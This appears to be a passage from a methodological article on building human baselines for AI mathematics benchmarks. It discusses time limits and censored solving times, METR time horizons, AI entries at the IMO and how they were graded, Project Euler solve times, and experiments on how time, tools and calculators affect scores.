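The test was too easy to separate the top two scorers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the gold medallist made only small arithmetic errors, and an expert could in theory reach 100% with enough time. An average of three minutes per problem leaves little time for checking. The other students' totals out of 20 don't show whether they didn't see how to solve a problem, made a slip or ran out of time.

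### Who takes part and when they stop

A single human average is easier to defend when solvers' backgrounds have less effect on their scores. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked individually in a conference room in 90-minute sessions. No trait that participants reported, including mathematical background, clearly predicted how well they did.

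Participants solved 62% of the 13,405 grids they attempted, and 66% when only the final puzzles selected by Chollet and colleagues are counted. Between two and ten people tried each final puzzle, and at least two solved it. The 100% solve rate for these puzzles therefore pools results across people, while the 66% is the success rate of individual attempts.

Each participant received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. The median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes, and solving puzzles at that pace would earn about $136 an hour in bonuses. Anyone stuck on a hard puzzle could therefore expect to earn more by moving on. The median for all attempts was 2.3 minutes, which suggests that people who failed didn't persist much longer than people who succeeded.

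In GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, experts answer questions in their own subject, and non-experts try the same questions with access to the web. If the non-experts do much worse, searching hasn't made up for their lack of training. A similar comparison would have helped with the FrontierMath competition, where it was unclear how much a lack of specialists lowered the teams' scores. Organisers could give a topology problem to topologists and to number theorists with a search engine, and record how long each group took.

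METR has timed people on much longer tasks, mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* draws on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR used two different stopping rules for its longer tasks:

| | Work to a threshold | Work for a fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Reach a target score | Get the best score you can in eight hours |
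| What METR measured | Time taken | Score achieved |
| Tasks | 97 tasks, from 1 minute to 30 hours | 7 machine-learning research problems |
| How a model succeeds | It reaches the same target score | It reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours |

A threshold suits a mathematics problem with one correct answer, because more work after finding it adds nothing. For a problem without a natural end, such as making a program run faster, a fixed time is more suitable. The instructions set the eight hours in the right-hand column, so that figure doesn't measure how quickly people could have reached that score. Participants could use AI tools during those hours.

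About half of the attempts at these longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558). Some people lacked the expertise, while others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. METR also paid bonuses for success, which encouraged people to guess or to quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. By the same calculation, METR's human participants had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers the 1.5-hour estimate artificially low because of the payment scheme.

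*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that these human success rates, though imperfect, are a better standard than a fixed 50%. If people complete 30% of the eight-hour tasks and a model completes 40%, the model does better than the people but still misses the 50% mark. The objection is sensible, but it doesn't fix the human data. If half of the people who failed had stopped trying, the model should be compared with a success rate well above 30%. A mathematics baseline could reduce this problem by paying for every hour worked, with a bonus for correct answers that doesn't depend on speed.

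Even willing professionals can differ greatly in speed if some already know the material. On issues from METR's own software, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A mathematician who has already used the key lemma could have a similar advantage over an equally able colleague who has to find it. A report should therefore include a participant profile with solving times, just as it should with scores.

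### How a time limit shortens the average

Suppose ten mathematicians work separately on the same problem. With unlimited time, nine would solve it, after 20, 40, 60, 90, 150, 210, 300, 420 and 600 minutes, and the tenth never would. The table shows what organisers would record under three time limits if everyone kept working until they solved the problem or time ran out.

| Limit | Solved | Mean time of successful attempts | Total time ÷ number of successes | Time by which half had solved it |
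|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3/10 | 40 minutes | 540 ÷ 3 = 180 minutes | Not reached |
| 4 hours | 6/10 | 95 minutes | 1,530 ÷ 6 = 255 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 10 hours | 9/10 | 210 minutes | 2,490 ÷ 9 ≈ 277 minutes | 150 minutes |

With a longer time limit, the mean time of successful attempts rises from 40 to 210 minutes, although the people and the problem are the same. With a one-hour limit, the mean cannot exceed an hour, however hard the problem is. Statisticians call the unfinished attempts censored, because the organisers know only that each would have taken longer than the limit.

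*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which tests people and models on interactive puzzle environments, has an explicit time limit of this kind. The organisers asked participants to wrap up after 20 minutes in an environment and stopped them after 30. They also defined an attempt as lasting less than 30 minutes. Taken literally, this definition excludes anyone who was stopped at the limit, so the slowest participants would be missing from both the success rate and the solving times.

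METR acknowledges in its software paper that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter. The bias is worst for long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. METR still excluded failed attempts, partly because many had causes that don't apply to models. According to METR (2026), its estimates would have been higher if it had treated each failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted.

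As one correction, the fourth column of the table gives the expected total time if people tried the problem one after another until somebody solved it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used this idea for mathematics. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the expected total is the solving time divided by the success rate.

The correction can be very large. For a mock version of the AIME, a US contest with 15 questions in three hours, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives the last question about 24 minutes. METR also assumed that a strong contestant has a 10% chance of solving that question, which raises the corrected time to about four hours, longer than the whole exam. This is a reasonable estimate of the effort a group of such contestants would need to produce one correct answer, but it doesn't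 mean that any one of them would solve the question in four hours of work.

### Success by time

Organisers don't have to reduce the results to one average. They can report the share of attempts that had succeeded by each point in time:

S(t) = (attempts with a correct answer within time t) ÷ (all attempts)

In the example, S is 30% after one hour, 60% after four and 90% after ten. A reader interested in a four-hour limit can use 60%, and one interested in a full working day can look further along the curve. If people work the same way under both limits, a longer study extends the curve without changing the part a shorter one measured. The time by which half the participants have solved the problem is then also the same for the four-hour and ten-hour limits.

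People who leave early make the solve rate harder to calculate. Suppose ten mathematicians have four hours to solve a problem, and two leave after 100 minutes. One of them would have solved it in 210 minutes, and the other would never have solved it. Five of the remaining eight solve it. The solve rate is 50% if the two who left count as failures and 5/8 ≈ 63% if they are excluded.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial, gives a figure in between. After 90 minutes, four of the ten people have solved the problem and 60% have not. The two people then leave, and one of the remaining four solves it at 150 minutes. The estimated share who haven't solved it becomes 0.60 × 3/4 = 45%, so the estimated success rate is 55%.

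This method assumes that people who left would have done as well as those who stayed. That may be true of people who left for reasons unrelated to the problems, but people often quit because they are stuck, which makes the estimate too high. Organisers should therefore ask people why they stopped. They could also publish the 50% figure alongside the 55%.

A short time limit underestimates people's ability more when slow solvers would have succeeded with more time. Chollet and colleagues' faster participants also tended to be more accurate, so slowness on these two-minute puzzles wasn't generally a sign of greater care. Research problems may be different, because a mathematician can spend a day learning a technique and then solve the problem with it.

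*PaperBench* tracked human progress over a much longer period, though it measured partial credit instead of the share of problems solved. Eight people who had or were working towards PhDs in machine learning made three separate attempts to replicate each of four papers. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and kept timesheets, and the researchers graded copies of their work saved at different points. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but people overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

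However, the human figures come from the best of the three attempts at each paper, whereas o1's are averages over three runs. After the first week, the researchers let only the best attempt at each paper continue, so a participant who had spent that week reading and planning could not catch up. The later part of the curve therefore covers people who started well, and a typical participant might have overtaken o1 later or not at all.

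METR decided against measuring a curve for each task because that would have taken too many attempts. This is also a good reason not to publish separate curves for 50 mathematics problems with four solvers each, but the 200 attempts together would give a useful curve for the whole set. If we ignore differences between solvers, the standard error at any point would be at most √(0.25 ÷ 50) ≈ 7 percentage points.

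### What timing mathematicians would cost

Estimating how long each individual problem takes requires more data. METR (2026) compared people who had completed the same software tasks and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length. Under METR's statistical model, the geometric mean of n successful times has an 80% range of

true length × or ÷ exp(1.28 × 0.78 ÷ √n)

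where 0.78 is the standard deviation of the logarithm of one person's time. A single timing has a factor of 2.7, three have 1.8 and six have 1.5. Getting within 25% would take about 20 successful solvers. Mathematicians' times may well vary more than this, since one good idea can save a day of work.

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes its human solving times as reliably reproducible. At least three computing graduates timed themselves with a stopwatch on each of a set of search and coding tasks, and their times had an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't contradict METR's result. Agreement scores of this kind compare the differences between people with the differences between tasks, so they can be high when the same tasks take everyone longest, even if some people take twice as long as others.

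The graduates also started the stopwatch only after reading the task. METR watched 50 recordings of its participants and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. When the clock starts could therefore change the result several-fold for short problems, but it matters much less for a problem that takes a day.

Researchers most often leave the longest and hardest tasks untimed. To save money, the stopwatch study used published estimates for its hardest coding problems. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. METR relied on estimates for the others, and when it checked such estimates against measured times, 80% were within a factor of four.

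Counting only successful attempts also makes the long tasks look too short. But some tasks are in the longest group only because their measured times happened to be too high, so that group probably looks too long. METR tentatively estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths would reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

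In mathematics, researchers have mostly used easier methods. To get human times for MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa built a simple app and attempted 28 problems without a calculator, solving 24. In 2026, Son and colleagues reported scores by team, and Holmes and Schmitt used public solving times, which probably understate how long strong solvers usually need. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) asked the mathematicians who contributed its research problems to estimate their difficulty, for example from how long the solution had taken. This gives one time per problem, from someone who solved it and may have chosen it because it suited their expertise.

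In 2025 METR listed FrontierMath among the benchmarks that lacked human times and said it would like to see them collected. A study could do this by giving each of 50 FrontierMath problems to four mathematicians, who would work alone for up to eight hours on each problem. This would take up to 1,600 person-hours (50 × 4 × 8), about nine times as many as the FrontierMath competition. At the Soohak participants' rate of $76 an hour, the fees would come to about $120,000. By contrast, the 1,260 attempts for *Humanity's First Exam* took roughly 32 hours in total, with a median time of a minute and a half.

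If half of the mathematicians' attempts succeeded, each problem would have times from two successful attempts on average. By METR's formula, a solving time estimated from two successes would have an 80% chance of falling between half and double the true value, before any correction for the people who failed.

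## Contest results and public solve times used as baselines

Contests and puzzle websites record how large numbers of people do on hard mathematics problems, and researchers can use these results without paying anyone. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had 666 contestants, so the standard error of a problem's solve rate is at most √(0.25 ÷ 666) ≈ 2 percentage points, compared with up to 18 points for the eight FrontierMath teams.

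Contestants want to win, and they all sit the same paper under the same rules. The problems are new, so a model that finished training before the contest can't have memorised the solutions. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built on this idea, tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year. Proof contests also have experienced graders who agree in advance how many points to give for each kind of partial progress.

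Researchers who use contest results as baselines can't choose who takes part or which tools contestants use. Contestants have usually practised on similar problems, sometimes for years, so their scores are a poor guide to how well equally able mathematicians without that training would do. Many contests also ban calculators, computers and books, so their results are unsuitable as a baseline for people using non-AI tools.

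### Who competes at the olympiad

The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) limit each country to six contestants, who must be under about 20 and still at school in the previous December. Epoch AI points out that the limit is the same whatever the country's population, so the contestants aren't simply the best school students in the world. China's seventh-best student can't compete, even if she could beat most of the field. A model's percentile among contestants therefore compares it with a group shaped by national quotas.

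Professional mathematicians can't compete, though Epoch AI notes that the hardest problems are sometimes very difficult even for them. In 2026, the organisers invited deputy team leaders and some observers to sit the exam unofficially. Their scores could provide a rough adult baseline on the same problems.

Medals measure performance relative to other contestants. Normally at most half the contestants win one, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly 1/2 × 1/6 ≈ 8% get gold. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, and five were needed in the other seven. A model that reliably solves four problems could therefore win gold one year and silver the next.

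Results on a single problem depend partly on how contestants divide their time. They know that the last problem of each day is usually the hardest, and many would do better to work on the other two. If 2% of contestants solve problem 6, we can't conclude that the other 98% made a serious attempt and failed.

The official results also don't record how long contestants spent on each problem. When OpenAI announced its 2025 score, its researcher Alexander Wei estimated that top humans take about 100 minutes per IMO problem, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. This is close to the 90 minutes per problem that the exam allows, but a single average can hardly describe both the easiest and the hardest problems.

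### The AI entries of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Google combined two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for silver. A year later, new models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems and scored 35, just enough for gold. The companies disclosed these conditions:

| | Contestants | Google, 2024 | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
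|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sittings of 4.5 hours | Two to three days | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sittings of 4.5 hours |
| Form of the problems | Written statements in up to three languages | Formal languages such as Lean, after experts translated the statements | Official statements | Official statements |
| Aids | Writing and drawing instruments | Specialised systems for formal proofs and geometry | A curated collection of solutions, and general hints on IMO problems | No tools or internet |

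Google's 2024 systems took roughly five to eight times as long as the nine hours that contestants get. Epoch AI didn't find this particularly relevant, because engineers can usually speed up a system once it can solve a problem at all. That is reasonable when judging whether a machine can solve the problems. But the extra time matters when comparing machines with contestants, who might also solve more problems if they had three days, as in Tao's imagined olympiad.

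The 2025 entries kept to the official time, but a time limit restricts a company much less than a person. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's model explored several possible solutions at once and could combine them before answering. Each company submitted only one solution per problem, so the graders didn't choose the best of several, but a system can still produce many candidates in 4.5 hours and select one to submit.

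Google's hints and collection of solutions would still be available for the next olympiad, so it is fair to treat them as part of the system. The 2024 translations are different because experts had to translate each new problem and might have made it easier in the process.

### Who checked the 2025 scores

A contestant's team leaders and the host's coordinators normally mark each solution independently and then meet to agree on a score from 0 to 7. If they can't agree, they refer the case to senior coordinators and, as a last resort, to the jury of team leaders. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) explains that both sides use a marking scheme written before the exam, which covers the usual kinds of partial progress. vEnhance is the online name of Evan Chen, who was a coordinator in both years.

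Luong and Lockhart write that IMO coordinators "officially graded and certified" Google's results by the same criteria as the students' solutions. They also quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's score of 35 points. OpenAI didn't use this process. It explained in its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

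Some people at the event objected to such descriptions. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Marking them this way skipped the leaders' input and the discussions that keep marks consistent. *IMO 2025* (2025), an attendee's account, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two coordinators isn't the same as going through the approved channels.

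The objections matter less for these scores than for others, because marking schemes and long discussions are most useful for deciding whether an incomplete proof deserves two points or three. Both companies' totals came from five complete solutions worth seven points each and a zero on the other problem, so a grader mainly had to check whether the proofs were correct. Dolinar's confirmation is good evidence that Google's proofs were correct.

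A correct solution is not evidence of how the model produced it. In a statement that the contest's hosts passed on to the Australian newsletter The Sizzle, Dolinar wrote that the IMO "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used". The organisers also couldn't confirm whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google noted in its announcement that the IMO's review didn't cover the company's system or processes. OpenAI's claim to have followed the same rules as the contestants therefore depends on the company's own account.

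### The 2026 olympiad

The regulations for the 2026 contest in Shanghai contain no clause on AI entries, but the companies that took part still faced restrictions. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, they received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social media company, said the rules also banned human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading.

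Xiaohongshu and Huawei both reported perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 contestants achieved. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of a family of three. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said four other AI models also scored 42 when he gave them the problems. His test was informal and not a contest entry, but it suggests that the two companies' results weren't exceptional.

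These conditions are better than marking at a party, but giving the companies the problems late doesn't by itself prevent human help. The Standard didn't report the length of the time limit or how much computation the models used. A contestant and a model that both scored 42 points may still have done very different amounts of work.

Other olympiads have also had to decide how to handle AI companies. In the IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025), a member of the committee that runs the informatics olympiad cites the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning. The olympiad in artificial intelligence has a separate track for AI models, where each organisation may enter at most three models, only one of which may be unavailable to the public, and all entries appear on one leaderboard (IOAI, 2026). These rules make it harder for a company to enter dozens of versions and advertise the luckiest, though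 contestants and models are still ranked separately.

The contest also can't distinguish among the best entrants, since a model that could solve much harder problems would still tie with the seven students who got perfect scores.

### Five moderate problems and one brutal one

The 2025 IMO scores had a similar weakness for a different reason. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. A higher rating means the problem is harder for people.

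| Problem | Rating | What the gold-medal models did |
|---|---|---|
| 1, combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with much more algebra than people need |
| 2, geometry | 20 | Solved it by a long calculation |
| 3, number theory | 25 | Solved it in much the same way as people |
| 4, number theory | 15 | Solved it in much the same way as people |
| 5, algebra | 15 | Solved it in much the same way as people |
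| 6, combinatorics | 50 | Didn't find the answer |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had five problems with a difficulty rating of 25 or below and one rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. The 2025 results therefore could not show whether a model could solve problems rated between 25 and 50.

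To see why this matters, suppose one model solves every problem rated up to 25 and nothing harder, and another solves every problem rated up to 45.

| | 2025 ratings: 5, 20, 25, 15, 15, 50 | Invented contest: 5, 20, 35, 10, 25, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that solves up to 25 | 5 problems, 35 points | 4 problems, 28 points |
| Model that solves up to 45 | 5 problems, 35 points | 6 problems, 42 points |

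These models would have scored the same on the 2025 contest, but they score 14 points apart on the other one. The same difference in difficulty between contests makes it hard to compare real systems across years. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, so Epoch AI could not conclude from the 2025 gold medals that the newer models had caught up with it. Google's Deep Think had also solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 before the IMO.

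Human difficulty ratings don't reliably predict which problems are hard for models. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but none of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved it. The gold-medal models used paragraphs of algebra to prove that removing a line along one side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which people can simply see.

Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. That finding is useful regardless of who won a medal, but six problems are a small sample. Even if we treat them as randomly chosen, the 95% Wilson interval for a success rate of five out of six is 44% to 97%.

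### Project Euler's fastest solvers

Project Euler publishes solving times, counted from a problem's release, which gives it an advantage over the IMO. Holmes and Schmitt compared these times with token use and also used them to estimate AI models' time horizons on their 50 problems, released between May 2025 and April 2026. They took the geometric mean of the five fastest times (the fifth root of their product), which reduces the effect of one slow solver. If four people take 10 minutes and a fifth takes 160, the ordinary mean is 40 minutes but the geometric mean is about 17.

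They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the human time for a problem, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. The three strongest models had horizons of 4.28 hours (GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting), 3.38 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) and 2.57 hours (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

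These figures are imprecise because each model succeeded in almost 90% of its attempts, and only three or four problems took humans longer than its horizon. The 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. The human solve time at which a model's success falls to 80% is better supported, at about 1.3 hours for all three models.

The choice of five solvers affects the result even more. Holmes and Schmitt recalculated the horizons with different numbers of fast solvers:

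| Fastest solvers included | Average human time per problem | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 3 | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | 37 minutes | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 20 | 63 minutes | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
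| 50 | 195 minutes | 107.1 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

Every row uses the same model attempts, yet GPT-5.4's horizon rises 40-fold across them. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro when the baseline uses ten solvers or fewer, but behind it with 20 or 50. Replacing the fitted curve with a simple exponential has a much smaller effect, moving GPT-5.4's horizon from 4.3 to 4.1 hours. Anyone quoting these horizons should therefore state how many solvers the baseline includes.

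There is no obviously right number of solvers to include in the baseline, because adding more reduces one error and increases another. If the baseline includes only a few, it reflects the quickest people on each problem, who may be different every time, so no single person might be able to match it across all 50 problems. If it includes many, some of them will have started late. Someone who finds a problem ten hours after publication and solves it in one hour has a recorded time of 11 hours.

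The fastest times also tend to get shorter as more people try. Suppose solving times vary as much as they did among METR's software professionals, with a standard deviation of 0.78 on the logarithmic scale. The geometric mean of the five fastest times is then about a fifth of a typical solver's time if 100 people start at once, and about a ninth if 1,000 do. A website that becomes more popular could therefore record faster solves, making models' horizons seem shorter, even if the problems and everyone's ability stay the same.

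Holmes and Schmitt argue that their horizons are lower bounds on those a fixed panel of strong solvers would give, if enough of the fastest solvers started promptly and worked without a break. They call this a substantial assumption, and nobody has checked it. The horizons date from April 2026, and the leading one had doubled about every 75 days over the previous year, so current models can probably handle considerably longer problems.

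Nobody supervised the solvers, so some of the fastest may also have used AI. Supervision seems to make a difference in school contests. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026) reports that Canada dropped a take-home qualifying test for its IMO team over cheating concerns, after students needed a perfect score to advance. Bradford also reports that results in supervised contests have hardly changed.

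### How MathArena limits the models

The model results in the Project Euler study came from MathArena, which allowed up to 200 code runs per attempt. Many models also had a cap on how much text they could generate, and attempts that would have exceeded it counted as failures. The human solvers could work as long as they liked.

People and models also had different incentives. People wanted to be among the first to answer correctly, and the website let them try again after a wrong answer without an explicit penalty. A model in the standard set-up gave one final answer per attempt, with no feedback and no incentive to finish quickly. A person might therefore submit a promising guess, while a model might keep checking its work and use many more tokens than necessary.

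Some of MathArena's agents could retry and learn whether an answer was right. GPT-5's time horizon was 0.56 hours on its own and 1.44 hours in one such set-up. Holmes and Schmitt caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the set-ups differed in several ways. The difference still shows how much a reported horizon can depend on the AI's set-up, even when the human times stay the same.

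To save money, MathArena also stops testing a model on new Project Euler problems once its developer releases a successor in the same class. GPT-5 was therefore tested on 28 of the 50 problems and GPT-5.4 on all of them, so even their success rates aren't directly comparable.

For the 2025 IMO, MathArena used more compute per answer by having each model write 32 solutions to a problem and then judge them in a knockout tournament to choose one. It did this four times, so each model wrote 128 solutions per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best result among the publicly available models, solving problem 3 in at least one of the four runs. The tournaments reportedly raised scores a good deal, so comparing these scores with those of contestants, who submit a single solution, favours the models.

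MathArena's more recent tests give models more realistic tools. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that since August 2026, each model has worked in the coding software recommended for it, with Python and a computer algebra system but no internet access. They block the internet because the questions now come from recent research papers, and a search could turn up the answers. In their experience, prompts, tool limits and technical failures can change a model's score substantially, so they inspect the runs before publishing.

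As models improved, MathArena retired its contest benchmarks in favour of research questions. The new questions are harder, but they don't come with results from hundreds of contestants, so anyone who wants a human score on them will have to recruit mathematicians.

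## Experiments that change time, tools or supervision

Comparing people who happened to work with different time limits or tools is a poor way to find out how much those conditions matter. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use*, gave calculus exams to nearly 7,000 American high-school students. Those whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives scored higher than those with simpler ones. The better calculators may have helped, but stronger students may also have been more likely to own one.

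To separate the two explanations, researchers have to decide who works under which condition. Suppose one group of mathematicians gets software and another doesn't. The difference between their scores is then

effect of software + (average ability of the first group − average ability of the second)

Random assignment makes the term in brackets zero on average, but the term can be far from zero in a single small study. Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 149 people into two groups for *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, and 46% of one group had a university degree, compared with 21% of the other.

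In a crossover design, everyone works under every condition, so differences in ability between participants cancel out when the conditions are compared. A mathematician who has already attempted a problem can't attempt it fresh, so the problems have to rotate between conditions. For example, half the participants attempt problem 1 with software and problem 2 without it, and the other half do the reverse. The order of the conditions has to rotate too, because people improve with practice and get tired.

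### Four ways of looking at a picture

No experiment appears to have varied time, tools or supervision for people solving hard benchmark problems in mathematics. The closest experiment uses questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,136 answers from 153 people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, and varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question first.

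In the main online study, each of 100 participants answered 240 questions, 60 in each of four conditions. Different people saw the same question in different conditions. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture too |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as the participant liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

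Scores were 14.0 percentage points higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest, with a 95% interval of 12.5 to 15.6. On one of the ten benchmarks the gap was 24 points. Knowing the question in advance raised scores by 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but by only 1.8 points when they got a glimpse, so testing advance knowledge only with glimpses would have made it seem to hardly matter.

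Of the 20 AI models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 outscored people in the hardest condition, but only 6 did in the easiest. Seven models fell below human level because people scored higher, while the models' answers stayed the same. The choice of condition mainly affects the result for models that score close to people. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in all four conditions.

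Nobody would choose an 80-millisecond limit for an ordinary baseline, so the 14-point difference is larger than two sensible studies are likely to show. The 5.2-point effect of reading the question first is more realistic, since either order could easily occur in practice. Larger pictures raised accuracy by only 2.7 points over the smallest, and how long a patterned image was shown after the picture had no detectable effect.

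The answer format had a larger effect than the viewing conditions. In a follow-up with 33 other people, restoring the original two to five answer options on 192 questions lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Most of this drop probably occurred because guesses were less likely to be right. In the easiest condition, people scored 73.6% with two options, where guessing would score 50%, and 57.8% with the original options, where guessing would score about 25%. Correcting for guessing gives similar scores of about 47% ((73.6 − 50) ÷ 50) and 44% ((57.8 − 25) ÷ 75). Mathematics benchmarks that ask for a specific number mostly avoid this problem.

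The published human score on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, is 99%, but people in the experiment never averaged above 61%. They couldn't zoom in, which may explain much of the gap. The two scores also come from different selections of questions and different answer formats, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap each difference caused.

### Half as much time again on the SAT

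The SAT, an American university admissions test, provides unusually good evidence about time limits in mathematics. It used to include one section that didn't count towards the score. Students didn't know which section it was, so they had good reason to try hard on all of them. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley gave some students fewer questions in that section, with the usual 30 minutes to answer them (*Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, 2003).

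| Mathematics questions in 30 minutes | Time per question | Compared with the usual time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72 seconds | 1 |
| 20 | 90 seconds | 1.25 times |
| 17 | 106 seconds | 1.47 times |

A comparison of scores on the questions that the test versions had in common found that extra time raised mathematics scores by less than 30 points on a scale from 200 to 800. Bridgeman (2012), in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, puts the average gain from nearly 50% more time at about 20 points, or roughly two more correct answers on a 60-question test (about 3 percentage points).

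Extra time helped strong students but not weak ones, a difference the average doesn't show. *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*, in Science News, describes a related study in which the statistician Howard Wainer and colleagues divided about 100,000 test-takers into ten groups. With 50% more time, high scorers could expect to gain almost 35 points in mathematics. Students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing, according to Bridgeman, and did worse on two of four mathematics sections. The hardest questions usually came last, so weaker students used the extra time to attempt questions they got wrong, and the SAT deducted marks for wrong answers. On a benchmark without this penalty, extra time wouldn't lower weaker students' scores in this way, but it still wouldn't help them.

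Cutting the number of questions gives people more time for each one without making the session longer. Bridgeman and Cline (2007), in *Effects of Extra Time on Performance on New SAT Questions*, instead allowed 40 minutes for sections designed to take 25. Organisers of a mathematics baseline could triple the person-minutes per problem by setting a third as many problems or by holding the session over three days, though three days would be more tiring.

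*Extra time in assessments*, a UK government review, found that the benefits of extra time varied so much between studies that it could only call them "test- and cohort-specific". Organisers therefore shouldn't use the 3-point gain on the SAT to adjust the score of a mathematics baseline.

### Calculators, search and AI

Morgan and Stevens also compared students with and without calculators, allowing about half to use one on a section whose questions didn't require it. Calculators substantially improved performance on only 3 of the 40 questions.

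The results were similar for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. In *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008) estimated that a calculator would raise the share of correct answers by about four percentage points on the questions most likely to be affected, and that most questions needed no adjustment. Their later chapter with the same title (2014) adds that students who used a calculator generally answered the affected questions faster, which could leave them more time for other problems under a tight time limit.

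These effects are small partly because the tests were written with questions that people can comfortably answer without a calculator. Computer algebra could help far more on research problems, so a fair test of non-AI tools would have to use problems from the benchmark itself.

The closest thing to such a test in advanced mathematics is a small crossover study of AI tools, *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026). Seven people, mostly researchers at postgraduate or postdoctoral level, had to rewrite six mathematical statements and their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Each person did three problems with any tools they liked and three without AI tools.

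Access to tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 50. Collins and colleagues found no clear effect on working time, but their interval runs from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so a large effect in either direction is possible. One problem remained unsolved even with help, so it gave no information about whether tools improve accuracy.

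The study shows that a crossover can detect a large effect with very few people. It can't show what a computer algebra system or an ordinary search engine would add, because participants could combine chatbots, automatic code completion and AI-based search for existing theorems. One participant said that a theorem search engine was what they missed most when working without tools. Giving some people only that search engine would have shown whether it accounted for much of the gain. The task was also to translate known proofs, so the result may not apply to finding proofs.

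### Supervised and unsupervised tests

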